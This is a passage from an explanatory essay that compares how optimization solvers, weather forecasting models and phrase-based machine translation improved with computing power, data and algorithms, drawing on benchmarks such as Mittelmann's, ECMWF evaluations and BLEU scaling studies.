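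Memory was the deciding factor in how quickly solvers could handle zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables published in 2008. No solver could handle it that year. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days on a machine with too little memory, which had to keep moving data to and from disk. Newer software later solved it in 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory.

Branch and bound can use many cores because each can process a different node at the same time, but better algorithms leave fewer nodes to divide among them. The old solvers finished 2 of 339 mixed-integer problems at the first node, and the new ones finished 25. Of the 13 hardest problems that only the new solvers could finish, 4 ran fastest on a single core. Koch and colleagues concluded that algorithms and hardware had begun to develop in different directions. This fits Sutton's claim that human ingenuity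 can make a program less able to exploit computation, though here that happens because the improved program needs less of it.

Graphics processors (GPUs) were harder for solvers to use. They perform thousands of identical operations at once, which suits dense tables of numbers, but the tables in optimization problems consist almost entirely of zeros. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs.

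### Linear programming on graphics processors

The solution was to use a different algorithm. The *primal-dual hybrid gradient* method, or PDHG, originally came from image processing. A Google team adapted it to linear programming in 2021 as PDLP. To minimize c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, it keeps a trial plan x and a vector y with one price for each constraint, and repeats two updates:

x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

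y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

The first line moves the plan towards lower cost at the current prices and sets negative amounts to zero. The second adjusts each price according to how far its constraint is from being met. The numbers τ and σ set the step sizes. Both lines need only multiplications by A or its transpose, which a GPU can divide among its cores. Simplex and barrier methods must solve systems of equations, a task that is much harder to divide. Engineers designed the new method by hand, and it does not learn from data.

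In *cuPDLP.jl*, Lu and Yang (2023) ran PDLP on a GPU and found it performed comparably to Gurobi on standard problems. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) reports that by October 2026, GPU versions of PDLP were available in Gurobi, COPT, Xpress, the open-source solver HiGHS and NVIDIA's cuOpt.

The gain from hardware alone is large. Rothberg (2025), in *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG*, reports that an H100 GPU ran PDHG's steps about 25 times as fast as a 16-core processor on large problems, and 11 times as fast as the 72-core processor in the same computer as the GPU.

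The biggest successes are on very large problems. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a problem with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight H200 GPUs. Google's published run of PDLP on a 32-core processor had taken 21 hours. The newer run was nearly 130 times faster, although it also used an improved algorithm. Adding GPUs doesn't always help, because they have to exchange results. On a shipping problem, 4,000 steps took 107 seconds on one GPU and 113 seconds on four.

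On ordinary problems the advantage is much smaller. In October 2025, Mittelmann's *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (2025) compared solvers on 65 linear programs. COPT averaged 25.3 seconds on a desktop processor and solved all 65. Its GPU version averaged 21.2 seconds on an H100 and solved 64, and cuOpt averaged 22.4 seconds and solved 62. The GPU solvers had a time limit of 1,000 seconds instead of 15,000, so their failures may have added less to their averages. By March 2026, with newer software and a B200 GPU, the GPU version of COPT averaged 15.1 seconds and cuOpt 18.0, according to an updated version of Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019).

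Results vary widely from problem to problem. In *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), Gurobi took 1,862 seconds on one problem that five GPU solvers each finished in 3 to 6 seconds. On another, Gurobi took 413 seconds, while the fastest GPU solver took 3.6 hours and the other four had not finished after 5 hours.

### The price in accuracy

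PDHG gets close to the answer quickly and then slows down. A barrier method does the reverse, and near the answer each step greatly reduces the remaining error. Rothberg (2026), in *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods*, measured the effect on 43 standard problems. PDHG ran on a GPU with three settings for the error it would tolerate, and Gurobi's barrier method ran on the same computer's ordinary processor. The last column is the average, over all the problems, of the worst error in each solution:

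| Method | Relative time | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2.29 | 0.0003 |
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | 3.56 | 0.00001 |
| Barrier | 1.16 | 0.00000001 |

The barrier method took 16% longer than the loosest version of PDHG, but its errors were millions of times smaller. The errors exceed the tolerances partly because the solver works on a simplified and rescaled problem, and converting the solution back to the original problem usually magnifies them.

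Crossover can repair an inaccurate solution, but it hardly benefits from extra cores. When Rothberg required exact corner solutions in the 2025 study, Gurobi's default combination of simplex and barrier was 2.75 times as fast as PDHG on the same 43-problem set. PDHG was 3 times as fast as Gurobi's default on 90 other, mostly much larger problems, which Rothberg had selected because PDHG did well on them.

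Rothberg co-founded Gurobi, and GPU methods do better in academic tests. Lu and Tang ran several solvers on 49 public problems after the same presolve step. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the best GPU solver averaged 20 seconds, while Gurobi's barrier method averaged 50 seconds on 16 processor cores. However, they switched off Gurobi's own presolve, counted each of its four failures as 15,000 seconds, and did not require corner solutions.

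Barrier methods may yet benefit from GPUs too. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (Montoison, Pacaud and colleagues, 2025) attributes growing interest in GPU versions to better routines for solving sparse systems of equations.

### Mixed-integer programs are harder to move

Branch and bound does not suit a GPU well, because different nodes can require different computations. It also benefits from exact corner solutions, which PDHG doesn't produce. Gurobi's *Using GPUs to Solve LPs vs MIPs* describes GPU branch and bound as an active area of research and says that most linear and mixed-integer problems still run better with simplex or barrier methods.

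Finding a good solution is easier to speed up than proving that no better one exists. In Mittelmann's 2026 results for 233 mixed-integer problems, cuOpt on an H100 GPU found a feasible solution for 225, and an average commercial solver found one for 227. But cuOpt proved its solution optimal for only 57 problems, compared with 180 for the commercial solver.

An update to GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) reports how much a new version of cuOpt improved on this test. The score reflects how quickly a solver finds good plans, and lower is better. On an unchanged GB10, a smaller NVIDIA system, the new version alone cut the score from 0.0887 to 0.0426. Updating the software and moving from an H100 to a B200 cut it from 0.0651 to 0.0383, a smaller proportional gain. The average commercial solver scored 0.0132.

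Learned components have not replaced hand-engineered ones either. Huang and colleagues describe neural networks that choose which variable to split on or propose partial plans, and some have beaten the open-source solver SCIP. But their gains are often limited to narrow families of problems, and networks trained on small problems often perform poorly on large ones.

Conventional software is still improving. Gurobi's *What's New* reports that version 14.0 is on average 26% faster than version 13.0 on mixed-integer programs and 24% faster with one form of the simplex method, though these are the vendor's own figures.

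## Weather prediction: finer simulation on larger computers

Learned systems overtook physics-based weather models on most standard scores in the 2020s, but the physics-based models kept their developers and funding. Much of the evidence comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecast scores go back to 1981.

### From observations to a forecast

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the method to Abbe and Bjerknes, who proposed at the turn of the twentieth century that forecasters start from the observed weather and use the laws of physics to calculate how it will change.

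Forecast centres have to estimate the current state of the atmosphere because instruments don't cover all of it. In *data assimilation*, a centre takes a short forecast made some hours earlier as a first guess and corrects it with new observations, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. Suppose the first guess for a town is 20°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 22°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. It is best to weight each value by one over the square of its typical error, so the first guess counts four times as much as the thermometer and the estimate is 20.4°C.

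Since 1997 ECMWF has used a method that adjusts the whole atmosphere at once, so that a simulation of the past several hours fits observations made at different times in that period. Forecasters call the result the *analysis*. ECMWF now collects 800 million observations a day and uses 60 million of them in its physical model, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The forecast model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each. The equations for motion, mass and heat give how fast each quantity is changing. The computer uses those rates to advance every cell by a few minutes of simulated time, then repeats the process.

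Many important processes are smaller than a grid cell, so scientists approximate them with formulas called *parameterizations*. Some use the average conditions in a cell to estimate how much rain and heat its small clouds will produce. Others cover radiation, turbulence and the drag of mountains on the wind.

Small errors in the analysis grow during the forecast, so centres also run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states and physics. If 15 of 50 forecasts produce rain, the estimated chance of rain is 30%. Error growth also limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at one to two weeks for high-impact events and about a month for large-scale weather patterns. Forecast scores could therefore level off because of the atmosphere itself, much as chess ratings can level off because of draws.

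### What a finer grid costs

In 2015, ECMWF's most detailed model had a grid spacing of 16 km, which gave it two million columns of cells. A ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps of ten minutes each, or about 2.9 billion column calculations. Halving the spacing to 8 km would give four times as many columns. The time step would also have to be about half as long, because weather crosses a smaller cell sooner. The forecast would then take 23 billion column calculations, eight times as many. If the number of vertical layers also doubled, the work would increase 16-fold.

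Bauer and colleagues estimate that computing power has grown tenfold every five years since the 1980s. At that rate, a centre could halve its grid spacing every four and a half years, or every six years if it also doubled the number of vertical layers each time.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that ECMWF refined its grid from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. If each halving of the grid spacing takes eight times as much computation, this required about 13,000 times as much. Tenfold growth every five years would have provided about 25 million times as much over the same period. Most of the extra computing power therefore probably went to other improvements, such as more layers, ensembles, more detailed physics and better data assimilation.

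A finer grid can also require new formulas. Existing parameterizations for thunderstorms are designed for grid cells larger than any storm. On grids of a few kilometres, the model starts to simulate part of a storm directly, and the old formula may count that part again. Scientists then have to rewrite it before the model can benefit fully from the larger computer.

### One more day per decade

Forecasters often judge a model by its *anomaly correlation*, which compares the forecast's departures from normal weather with the actual departures, usually in the pressure pattern about 5 km above the ground. A perfect forecast scores 100%. Bauer and colleagues call a forecast useful if it scores above 60% and highly accurate if it scores above 80%.

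By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day per decade. The six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. The gain was roughly steady for more than three decades while computing power grew exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecast came with about 100 times as much computing power.

One of ECMWF's headline scores is how many days ahead its single best forecast stays above 80%. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this score was still high but showed no clear recent improvement. However, the typical error of the six-day forecast reached its lowest level yet in both hemispheres, and the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

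ECMWF upgraded its physical model in November 2024. The upgrade improved ECMWF's ensemble scores for the upper atmosphere more than any other single upgrade since 2011, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. ECMWF upgraded the model again in May 2026.

ECMWF had already investigated an apparent plateau a decade earlier. From the end of 2009, the anomaly correlation of its six-day forecast stayed flat for more than three years, although tests showed that each new version of the model was better than the last. Thorpe (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, explains most of this with a formula that holds approximately when the model's weather is as variable as the real weather:

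anomaly correlation ≈ 1 − E² / (2A²)

Here E is the typical forecast error and A is the typical departure from normal weather. With an error of 53 metres and departures of 94 metres, the score is 84%. If the departures grow to 98 metres and the error stays the same, the score rises to 85.4%. Departures were unusually large from mid-2009 to mid-2011, which raised the score early in the period. Their return to normal then offset the model's continued improvement, so the score stayed level. The forecast error fell for most of the period.

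### Separating the causes

Thorpe also compared the current forecasts with those of a frozen system, which ECMWF kept running on new observations without changing the software. The frozen system used the late-2006 version of the model on an 80 km grid. Between 2001 and early 2013, the anomaly correlation of the six-day forecast rose by about 7.5 percentage points per decade for the operational system and about 1.5 for the frozen one. The frozen system could improve only through better observations, so about a fifth of the operational system's gain probably came from them and the rest from ECMWF's changes to the model, its grid and its data assimilation.

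Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to split that remainder. They combined the frozen forecasts with a simple mathematical model of how errors grow, which helps separate errors in the starting state from errors that the forecast model adds later. They concluded that improvements to the forecast model contributed most over 30 years. Better starting states made a large contribution around 2000, and additional observations contributed less. All the frozen forecasts came from the satellite era, so the study could not measure the value of having satellites compared with having none.

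Neither study separates hardware gains from software gains. Källén and Magnusson count a finer grid and better physics together as model improvements, and better data assimilation also takes more computation. The causes also depend on each other. Bauer and colleagues point out that more accurate physics improves the first guess, which lets the system use more observations. A frozen system doesn't get this benefit, so its results may understate how much new observations help a current model. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power cut three-day temperature errors by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, but that figure also includes software gains.

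The closest test of hardware alone comes from Destination Earth, a European Union programme that has run ECMWF's physical model daily on a 4.4 km grid since 2023. This should take at least eight times as much computation as the standard 9 km version. Haiden and colleagues report that the 4.4 km version's errors for temperature and wind near the ground are a few percent smaller. In the upper atmosphere, its errors have only recently started to fall below those of the standard version. The physical model therefore still improves with more computation, but slowly, by perhaps 1% per doubling.

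These forecasts also allow a rough crossed comparison, because both versions received the November 2024 upgrade. The upgrade improved the 4.4 km forecasts slightly more than the 9 km ones, which is a positive interaction, as with the logic solvers. However, this evidence comes from routine monitoring, not a controlled experiment.

Computing power can't make up for every missing observation. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014, which they traced to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept conditions in that region close to the later analysis, the error over Europe fell by about half.

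### Learned systems trained on the physical model's output

A learned weather system replaces the equations with a neural network. The network is trained to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one, and it makes a forecast by repeatedly applying that step to its own output (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*).

Most of these systems learned from ERA5, a *reanalysis* that ECMWF made by running its physical model and data assimilation over decades of observations. ERA5 fills the gaps between instruments, giving the network a complete picture of the atmosphere at every step. The leading systems also usually start each forecast from the analysis that the physical model helps produce.

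In 2023, ECMWF began running machine-learning models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, alongside its own forecasts. It then developed its own machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The single-forecast version went into operation on 25 February 2025, and a 51-member ensemble followed on 1 July.

Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS typically has 5–15% smaller errors than the physical model in the medium range. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to gaining half a day to a day. AIFS also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to make the storms too weak. For the upper atmosphere, Haiden and colleagues estimate that the learned systems are ahead by about a third of a day, or roughly three years of progress at the historical rate.

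The learned forecasts also take far less computation to run. A single graphics processor can produce one in minutes, and ECMWF describes AIFS as up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than the physical model. This comparison appears to cover only the forecast itself. The centre still needs the physical system's data assimilation, which Bauer and colleagues count as a sizeable part of the computation in a conventional forecast. AIFS also runs on a coarser grid, with 31 km spacing compared with 9 km for the physical model.

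Upgrades to the physical model can therefore make a learned one worse. AIFS has produced blobs of false rain far from any weather system, and slides from ECMWF (2026) attribute them partly to a change in the physical model's soil moisture. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that in tests before the May 2026 upgrade, the new analysis increased the existing AIFS's temperature errors by up to 20%.

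ECMWF retrained AIFS on a mixture of older analyses and five months of trial data from the new physical model. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that this removed much of the damage. Arctic temperature errors measured against the analysis were still up to 30% larger than before. But when measured against observations, the new AIFS ensemble still generally forecast Arctic temperatures better than the new physical model.

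The new version, AIFS v2, went into operation on 12 May 2026, the same day as the physical upgrade. It added forecasts of ocean waves, with wave-height errors about 10% smaller than the physical model's. Haiden and colleagues had also noticed that the physical model tends to catch up with learned systems unless their developers retrain them on recent analyses. By 2025, the physical model had slightly overtaken Pangu-Weather in the upper atmosphere.

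Researchers are trying to remove this dependence. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports progress at ECMWF on a system that forecasts directly from observations.

### Record-breaking weather

Learned systems might do worse in weather more extreme than any in their training data, whereas the equations of physics should still apply. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physical model did better than learned systems on record heat, cold and wind. The learned systems underestimated how often records would occur and how extreme they would be. According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, they did worse the further an event exceeded the old record. In the same article, Fischer calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing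 physical models too quickly. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, appeared in April 2026.

Part of the difference may come from how the learned systems were trained. Developers trained many of them to minimise the average squared error, which is lowest when a system forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 41°C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. Such a system would forecast the mean, 40°C, even though there is a 50% chance of a new record. A physical model simulates one possible outcome, so it might produce either temperature.

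Testing forecasts only on days when records occurred also leaves out false alarms, so in the same example, a forecaster who always said 42°C would look perfect.

Zhang joined a follow-up study of these problems, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared the physical model with three learned systems, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, on the weather of 2022. The physical model tended to do best when the test included only actual records, but the learned systems generally did better on measures that also penalised false alarms. The learned systems missed more records and gave fewer false alarms than the physical model. Most of the difference came from forecasts that were systematically too mild or too extreme, rather than from how well the models could tell when a record was likely.

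Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of averaging, because an ensemble can show both possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two learned ensembles, GenCast and Google's newer WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They compared both with ECMWF's physical ensemble, before and after a standard statistical correction. The first two columns of results are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last gives the range over forecasts up to five days ahead:

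| Ensemble | Improvement on all temperatures | Improvement on chance of record heat | Heat records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles were clearly better than the physical one, including at forecasting record heat. But a simple statistical correction gave the physical ensemble more than half of the same improvement, so much of its disadvantage came from easily corrected errors. However, the corrected ensemble forecast records too often. The test also covers only heat in a single year, before the physical model's large upgrade in 2024.

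The physical model may still predict extreme wind better than the learned systems. *Beyond the record* (2026) rechecked single forecasts of records in 2020. For heat and cold, the learned systems had smaller errors against ERA5, but the physical model did better against ECMWF's operational analysis. The physical model predicted the strength of record winds more accurately against both references. This fits AIFS's tendency to make tropical cyclones too weak.

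### An incumbent that kept its researchers

The physical model was still improving when learned systems overtook it. ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* reports continuing improvement before learned systems arrived, and ECMWF upgraded the model in November 2024, after they had taken the lead. This continued improvement contradicts the strong version of Sutton's claim, but the learned systems' lead on most scores fits the weak version. The scores do not show whether learned systems also gain more from each doubling of computing power.

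Unlike Stockfish's developers, who stopped improving their handcrafted evaluation, ECMWF still invests in both physical and machine-learned forecasting. It states in *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that its objective is "not to replace physically based modelling". The physical model still provides finer detail and simulates interactions between the atmosphere, ocean and ice. It also produces the data AIFS depends on.

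ECMWF began producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, in March 2026, according to its slides (ECMWF, 2026). The slides also list a version of the physical model for testing on graphics processors, which learned systems already use.

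## Phrase-based translation: counting more words

Phrase-based systems, the leading kind of machine translation from the 2000s until 2016, used computers mostly to count words in ever larger collections of text. A faster machine therefore helped mainly when the developers also had more text. Weather models, by contrast, improve on bigger computers because they can do more arithmetic on the same observations.

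### How a phrase-based system translates

To learn how to translate the Spanish phrase *la casa verde* ("the green house"), the system needs a *parallel corpus*, a collection of sentences with human translations, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament.

The computer first works out which words correspond in each pair of sentences. It has no dictionary, so it starts with rough guesses about which word translates which. In the usual procedure, described in the Google patent application *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008), the computer links words using its current guesses, updates the guesses from those links, and repeats. Because "house" keeps appearing in the translations of sentences that contain *casa*, the link between the two gets stronger with each round.

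Next it collects *phrase pairs*, where a phrase is any run of consecutive words. If the computer has linked *casa* to "house" and *verde* to "green", it can store *casa verde* with "green house" as well as the single words. It can't store *la casa* with "the house", because "green" stands between those two words in the English sentence. It calculates probabilities by counting. If *casa verde* occurs in 40 of the collected pairs, and 30 of those pair it with "green house", that translation gets a probability of 0.75.

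To translate a new sentence, the *decoder* builds the English from left to right. At each step it picks a Spanish phrase it has not yet translated and adds one of the stored English versions. There are too many combinations to try them all, so it keeps only the partial translations with the best scores, a method called *beam search*.

The score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the system had stored only single words. With invented numbers, two candidates might score as follows:

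| Feature | Weight | "the house green" | "the green house" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation probability (logarithm) | 1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Language model (logarithm) | 0.5 | −9 | −6 |
| Penalty for changing the word order | 0.3 | 0 | −2 |
| Weighted sum | | −5.5 | −4.6 |

The *language model* rates how likely the English is, and here its preference for "the green house" outweighs the penalty for reordering.

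People designed the features and the search, and chose phrases as the units of translation. The computer filled in the phrase table and its probabilities, then adjusted the weights to get the best translations of a few thousand sample sentences. Phrase-based translation therefore counts as engineered, like the statistical speech recognizers that Sutton discusses.

### BLEU

Most of the measurements below use *BLEU*, an automatic score that compares a system's output with a human translation. It counts matching *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human translation, then

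BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human translation, which lowers it.

Suppose the human translator wrote "the green house is on the hill near the river" and the system wrote "stands" instead of "is". The system matches 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 sequences of four. Its BLEU score is 66, although many readers would find nothing wrong with the sentence. Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over whole test sets, usually of thousands of sentences, and scores are comparable only if they come from the same set.

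### Stupid backoff

An n-gram language model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. The basic estimate is a ratio of counts:

P(house | the green) = count(the green house) / count(the green)

If "the green" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "house" follows it 50 times, the probability is 0.05.

Most longer sequences never occur even in a huge collection, and giving them a probability of zero would rule out good sentences. Standard models instead *back off* to a shorter sequence and apply a penalty that depends on the words they drop. Heafield (2011), in *Language Modeling*, gives the example of "of" following "iran is". The base-10 logarithm of the probability is −2.5 for "of" alone, with penalties of −1.4 for backing off from "is" and −0.4 for backing off from "iran is". The total is −4.3, or about 1 chance in 20,000. Calculating all the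 penalties so that the probabilities of the possible next words add up to one takes a lot of work on a large collection.

Google's team replaced these penalties with a constant and called the method *stupid backoff*:

S(word | context) = count(context, word) / count(context), if the whole sequence occurs in the text

S(word | context) = 0.4 × S(word | context without its first word), if it does not

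Suppose neither "the small green house" nor "small green house" occurs, but "green" occurs 100,000 times and "house" follows it 2,000 times. The score for "house" after "the small green" is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0032. These scores don't add up to one, so they aren't true probabilities, but they are enough for the decoder to compare candidates.

### Up to two trillion words

In a 2006 post that KDnuggets (2006) reprinted, Google's translation team reported that it had increased its training text tenfold several times, reaching a trillion words from public web pages. By 2007 the training text had grown to almost two trillion words. The resulting model was too large for one machine, so the team spread it over a cluster that the decoder queried over the network.

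The team's 2007 conference paper, which has the same title as the patent application, measured what the extra text was worth for translation from Arabic to English. The parallel corpus stayed the same, and only the language model's training text grew. The team added four kinds of text in turn:

| English text added | Size of the source (words and punctuation marks) | BLEU gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
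| English side of the parallel corpus | 237 million | 0.62–0.66 |
| News archives | about 5 billion | 0.56–0.70 |
| News from the web | 31 billion | 0.39–0.51 |
| General web pages | 1.8 trillion | 0.15 |

The ranges cover stupid backoff and *Kneser-Ney smoothing*, a standard method with calculated penalties, except in the last row, where the team used only stupid backoff. Stupid backoff was about a point worse on the smallest source, but the difference disappeared by the time the team added web news.

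At 0.15 points per doubling, one more BLEU point would take about 100 times as much web text. That doesn't prove that gains were shrinking for any one kind of text, because web pages are messier than news articles and less like the news in the test. The team also added the web pages last, when there was the least left to gain from them.

The same paper gives a rough limit on how much a more thorough search helped. To make so many experiments feasible, the team narrowed the beam, allowed less reordering and used a simpler mix of language models than in its competition system. Together, these changes lowered the score by 1.49 points at the largest training size. Some of that loss came from the simpler language model, so the extra search probably added less than 1.5 points.

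### Cheaper counting in the 2010s

The computing needed for counting fell quickly. In 2013, Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues built a Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion words of web text in 2.8 days on one machine (*Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*). They note that Google had needed 400 machines for two days to build one from 31 billion. That is over a thousand times fewer machine-days per word, although the machines were not alike. The new program kept and sorted most of its data on disk, so it needed far less memory than earlier programs.

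Heafield and colleagues then added the model to phrase-based systems that already used 7 billion words of English. Translation from Czech, French and Spanish improved by 0.8 BLEU points each. With 18 times as much text, the gain was about 0.2 points per doubling. The improvement in quality came from the additional data. Better software and hardware made it practical to count that much text, though running the finished model still took a machine with a terabyte of memory.

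A year later, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, used a public archive of billions of web pages. They removed duplicate lines, which made up about 80% of the English text, and still had 975 billion words and punctuation marks. According to *Estimating Large Language Models with KenLM*, the archive had held over 1.8 trillion before the final removal of duplicates, comparable to Google's 2007 collection. Google had considered a Kneser-Ney model of that size too computationally demanding, but Buck and his colleagues built theirs on a single machine. Researchers returned to counting at trillion-word scale in 2024.

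Buck and colleagues' models for several languages improved strong systems by 0.5 to 1.4 points. For translation from English to Spanish, they also measured the effect of adding the web text gradually:

| Lines of web text added | BLEU on the 2012 test | BLEU on the 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 50 million | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 200 million | 36.6 | 31.8 |
| 800 million | 37.3 | 31.8 |
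| 1.3 billion | 37.7 | 32.0 |

From 50 million lines onward, each doubling added about 0.3 points on the first test and 0.1 on the second. Google's 0.15 falls between these figures, so web text was still helping seven years later, at about the same low rate. Buck and colleagues warn that the gains may be overstated because some test sentences could also be in the web archive.

The value of extra text also depended on the languages. Guzman (2012) reports that another 662 million words of English improved translation from Spanish by 0.47 points but from German by only 0.06.

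### A predicted "performance wall"

Parallel text is much scarcer than text in one language because people have to translate it. Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008), in *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, measured how much adding more of it would help. They trained Moses, a widely used phrase-based system, on up to 1.26 million pairs of Spanish and English sentences from the European Parliament. They trained 200 systems, using 10 random samples at each of 20 sizes, and scored the output with NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer word sequences.

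The score rose quickly at first and then slowly, reaching about 7.5. Turchi and colleagues concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to bring significant improvements. They attributed this "performance wall" to language having a few very common words and an almost endless supply of rare ones, so that new text keeps containing phrases the system has never seen.

They also tested the systems on sentences from the training data. The score rose to about 11, compared with about 15 for the human translations. Most of these sentences were too long for the phrase table to hold whole, so the decoder had to assemble their translations from pieces. The result suggests that the human-designed structure could express much better translations if the table contained the right phrases. But the test favored the systems, because the table included pieces, up to seven words long, of the same translations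 they had to reproduce.

In another experiment, Turchi and colleagues randomly changed the probabilities in one system by up to 100%. The score fell by no more than 10%, so most of what the system had learned was in its list of phrases. A longer list needs more text, and training time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of text.

The plateau was less certain than it looked. Turchi and colleagues plotted the score against the number of sentences on a linear axis, which makes a steady gain per doubling look as if it is levelling off. They also drew their samples with replacement, so the same sentence pair could appear several times. A full-size sample would have contained only about 63% of the available pairs, which made the curve flatter at the top.

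To get past the limit, they recommended adding linguistic rules or letting the system request translations of sentences it had trouble translating. They acknowledged that a radically different representation of language might change the limits, and neural networks later provided one.

### Phrase-based and neural systems on the same text

A neural translation system turns the source sentence into lists of numbers and generates the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Similar words get similar numbers, so what the system learns about one can help with another. The system can also use the whole source sentence and everything it has generated so far, whereas a phrase-based system uses only short runs of words.

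Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system for English-to-Spanish translation. They started with 1/1024 of a parallel corpus of 385.7 million English words and doubled the share until they had used it all. The ordinary phrase-based system built its language model from the Spanish half of the same text. A second version always had a large language model built from 2 billion words. The full set of scores appears in slides by Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, and these are six of the eleven sizes:

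| English words in the parallel text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 million | 19.6 | 24.9 | 11.9 |
| 6 million | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the ordinary phrase-based system at about 15 million words, but it needed between 96 and 193 million to overtake the version with the large language model.

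Koehn and Knowles describe the neural curve as much steeper, and on average it was. Over the whole range, the neural system gained 3 points per doubling, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary phrase-based system. But the neural gains shrank from 5.6 points for the first doubling to 0.8 for the last. The last doubling also added 0.8 points to the phrase-based system, or 0.6 using the slightly lower final score in Koehn and Knowles's text. The two curves had nearly the same slope by then, and the neural system's lead came mostly from its faster gains between 6 and 100 million words.

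The phrase-based curve flattened slightly, from 1.4 points per doubling over the first half of the range to 1.0 over the second. It was still rising at the largest size, after the neural system had passed it. As with chess and weather, this contradicts the strong version of Sutton's claim and fits the weak one.

With the large language model, the phrase-based system gained 1.6 points from the first doubling of parallel text but only 0.3 from the last. Only the parallel text grew in this version, so some of the ordinary system's steadier gains must have come from its growing language model. The large model added 5.4 points with the least parallel text and 1.8 with the most, which suggests that parallel text and language-model training text could partly replace each other.

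These curves don't isolate the effect of computing power, because training on more text also takes more computation. On a machine twice as fast, a phrase-based system given the same text builds the same tables in half the time. Developers of a neural system can use the extra speed to train a larger network on the same text, but this experiment did not test that. Koehn and Knowles also found that searching more thoroughly, by widening the beam, improved the neural system's translations only up to a point, then made them worse.

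### A retuned neural system

Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the neural system did badly on small corpora because its settings suited large ones. They repeated the comparison on German-to-English translations of TED talks:

| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 | 2.1 |
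| Neural, older settings | 0.0 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| Neural, retuned | 16.6 | 32.8 | 3.2 |

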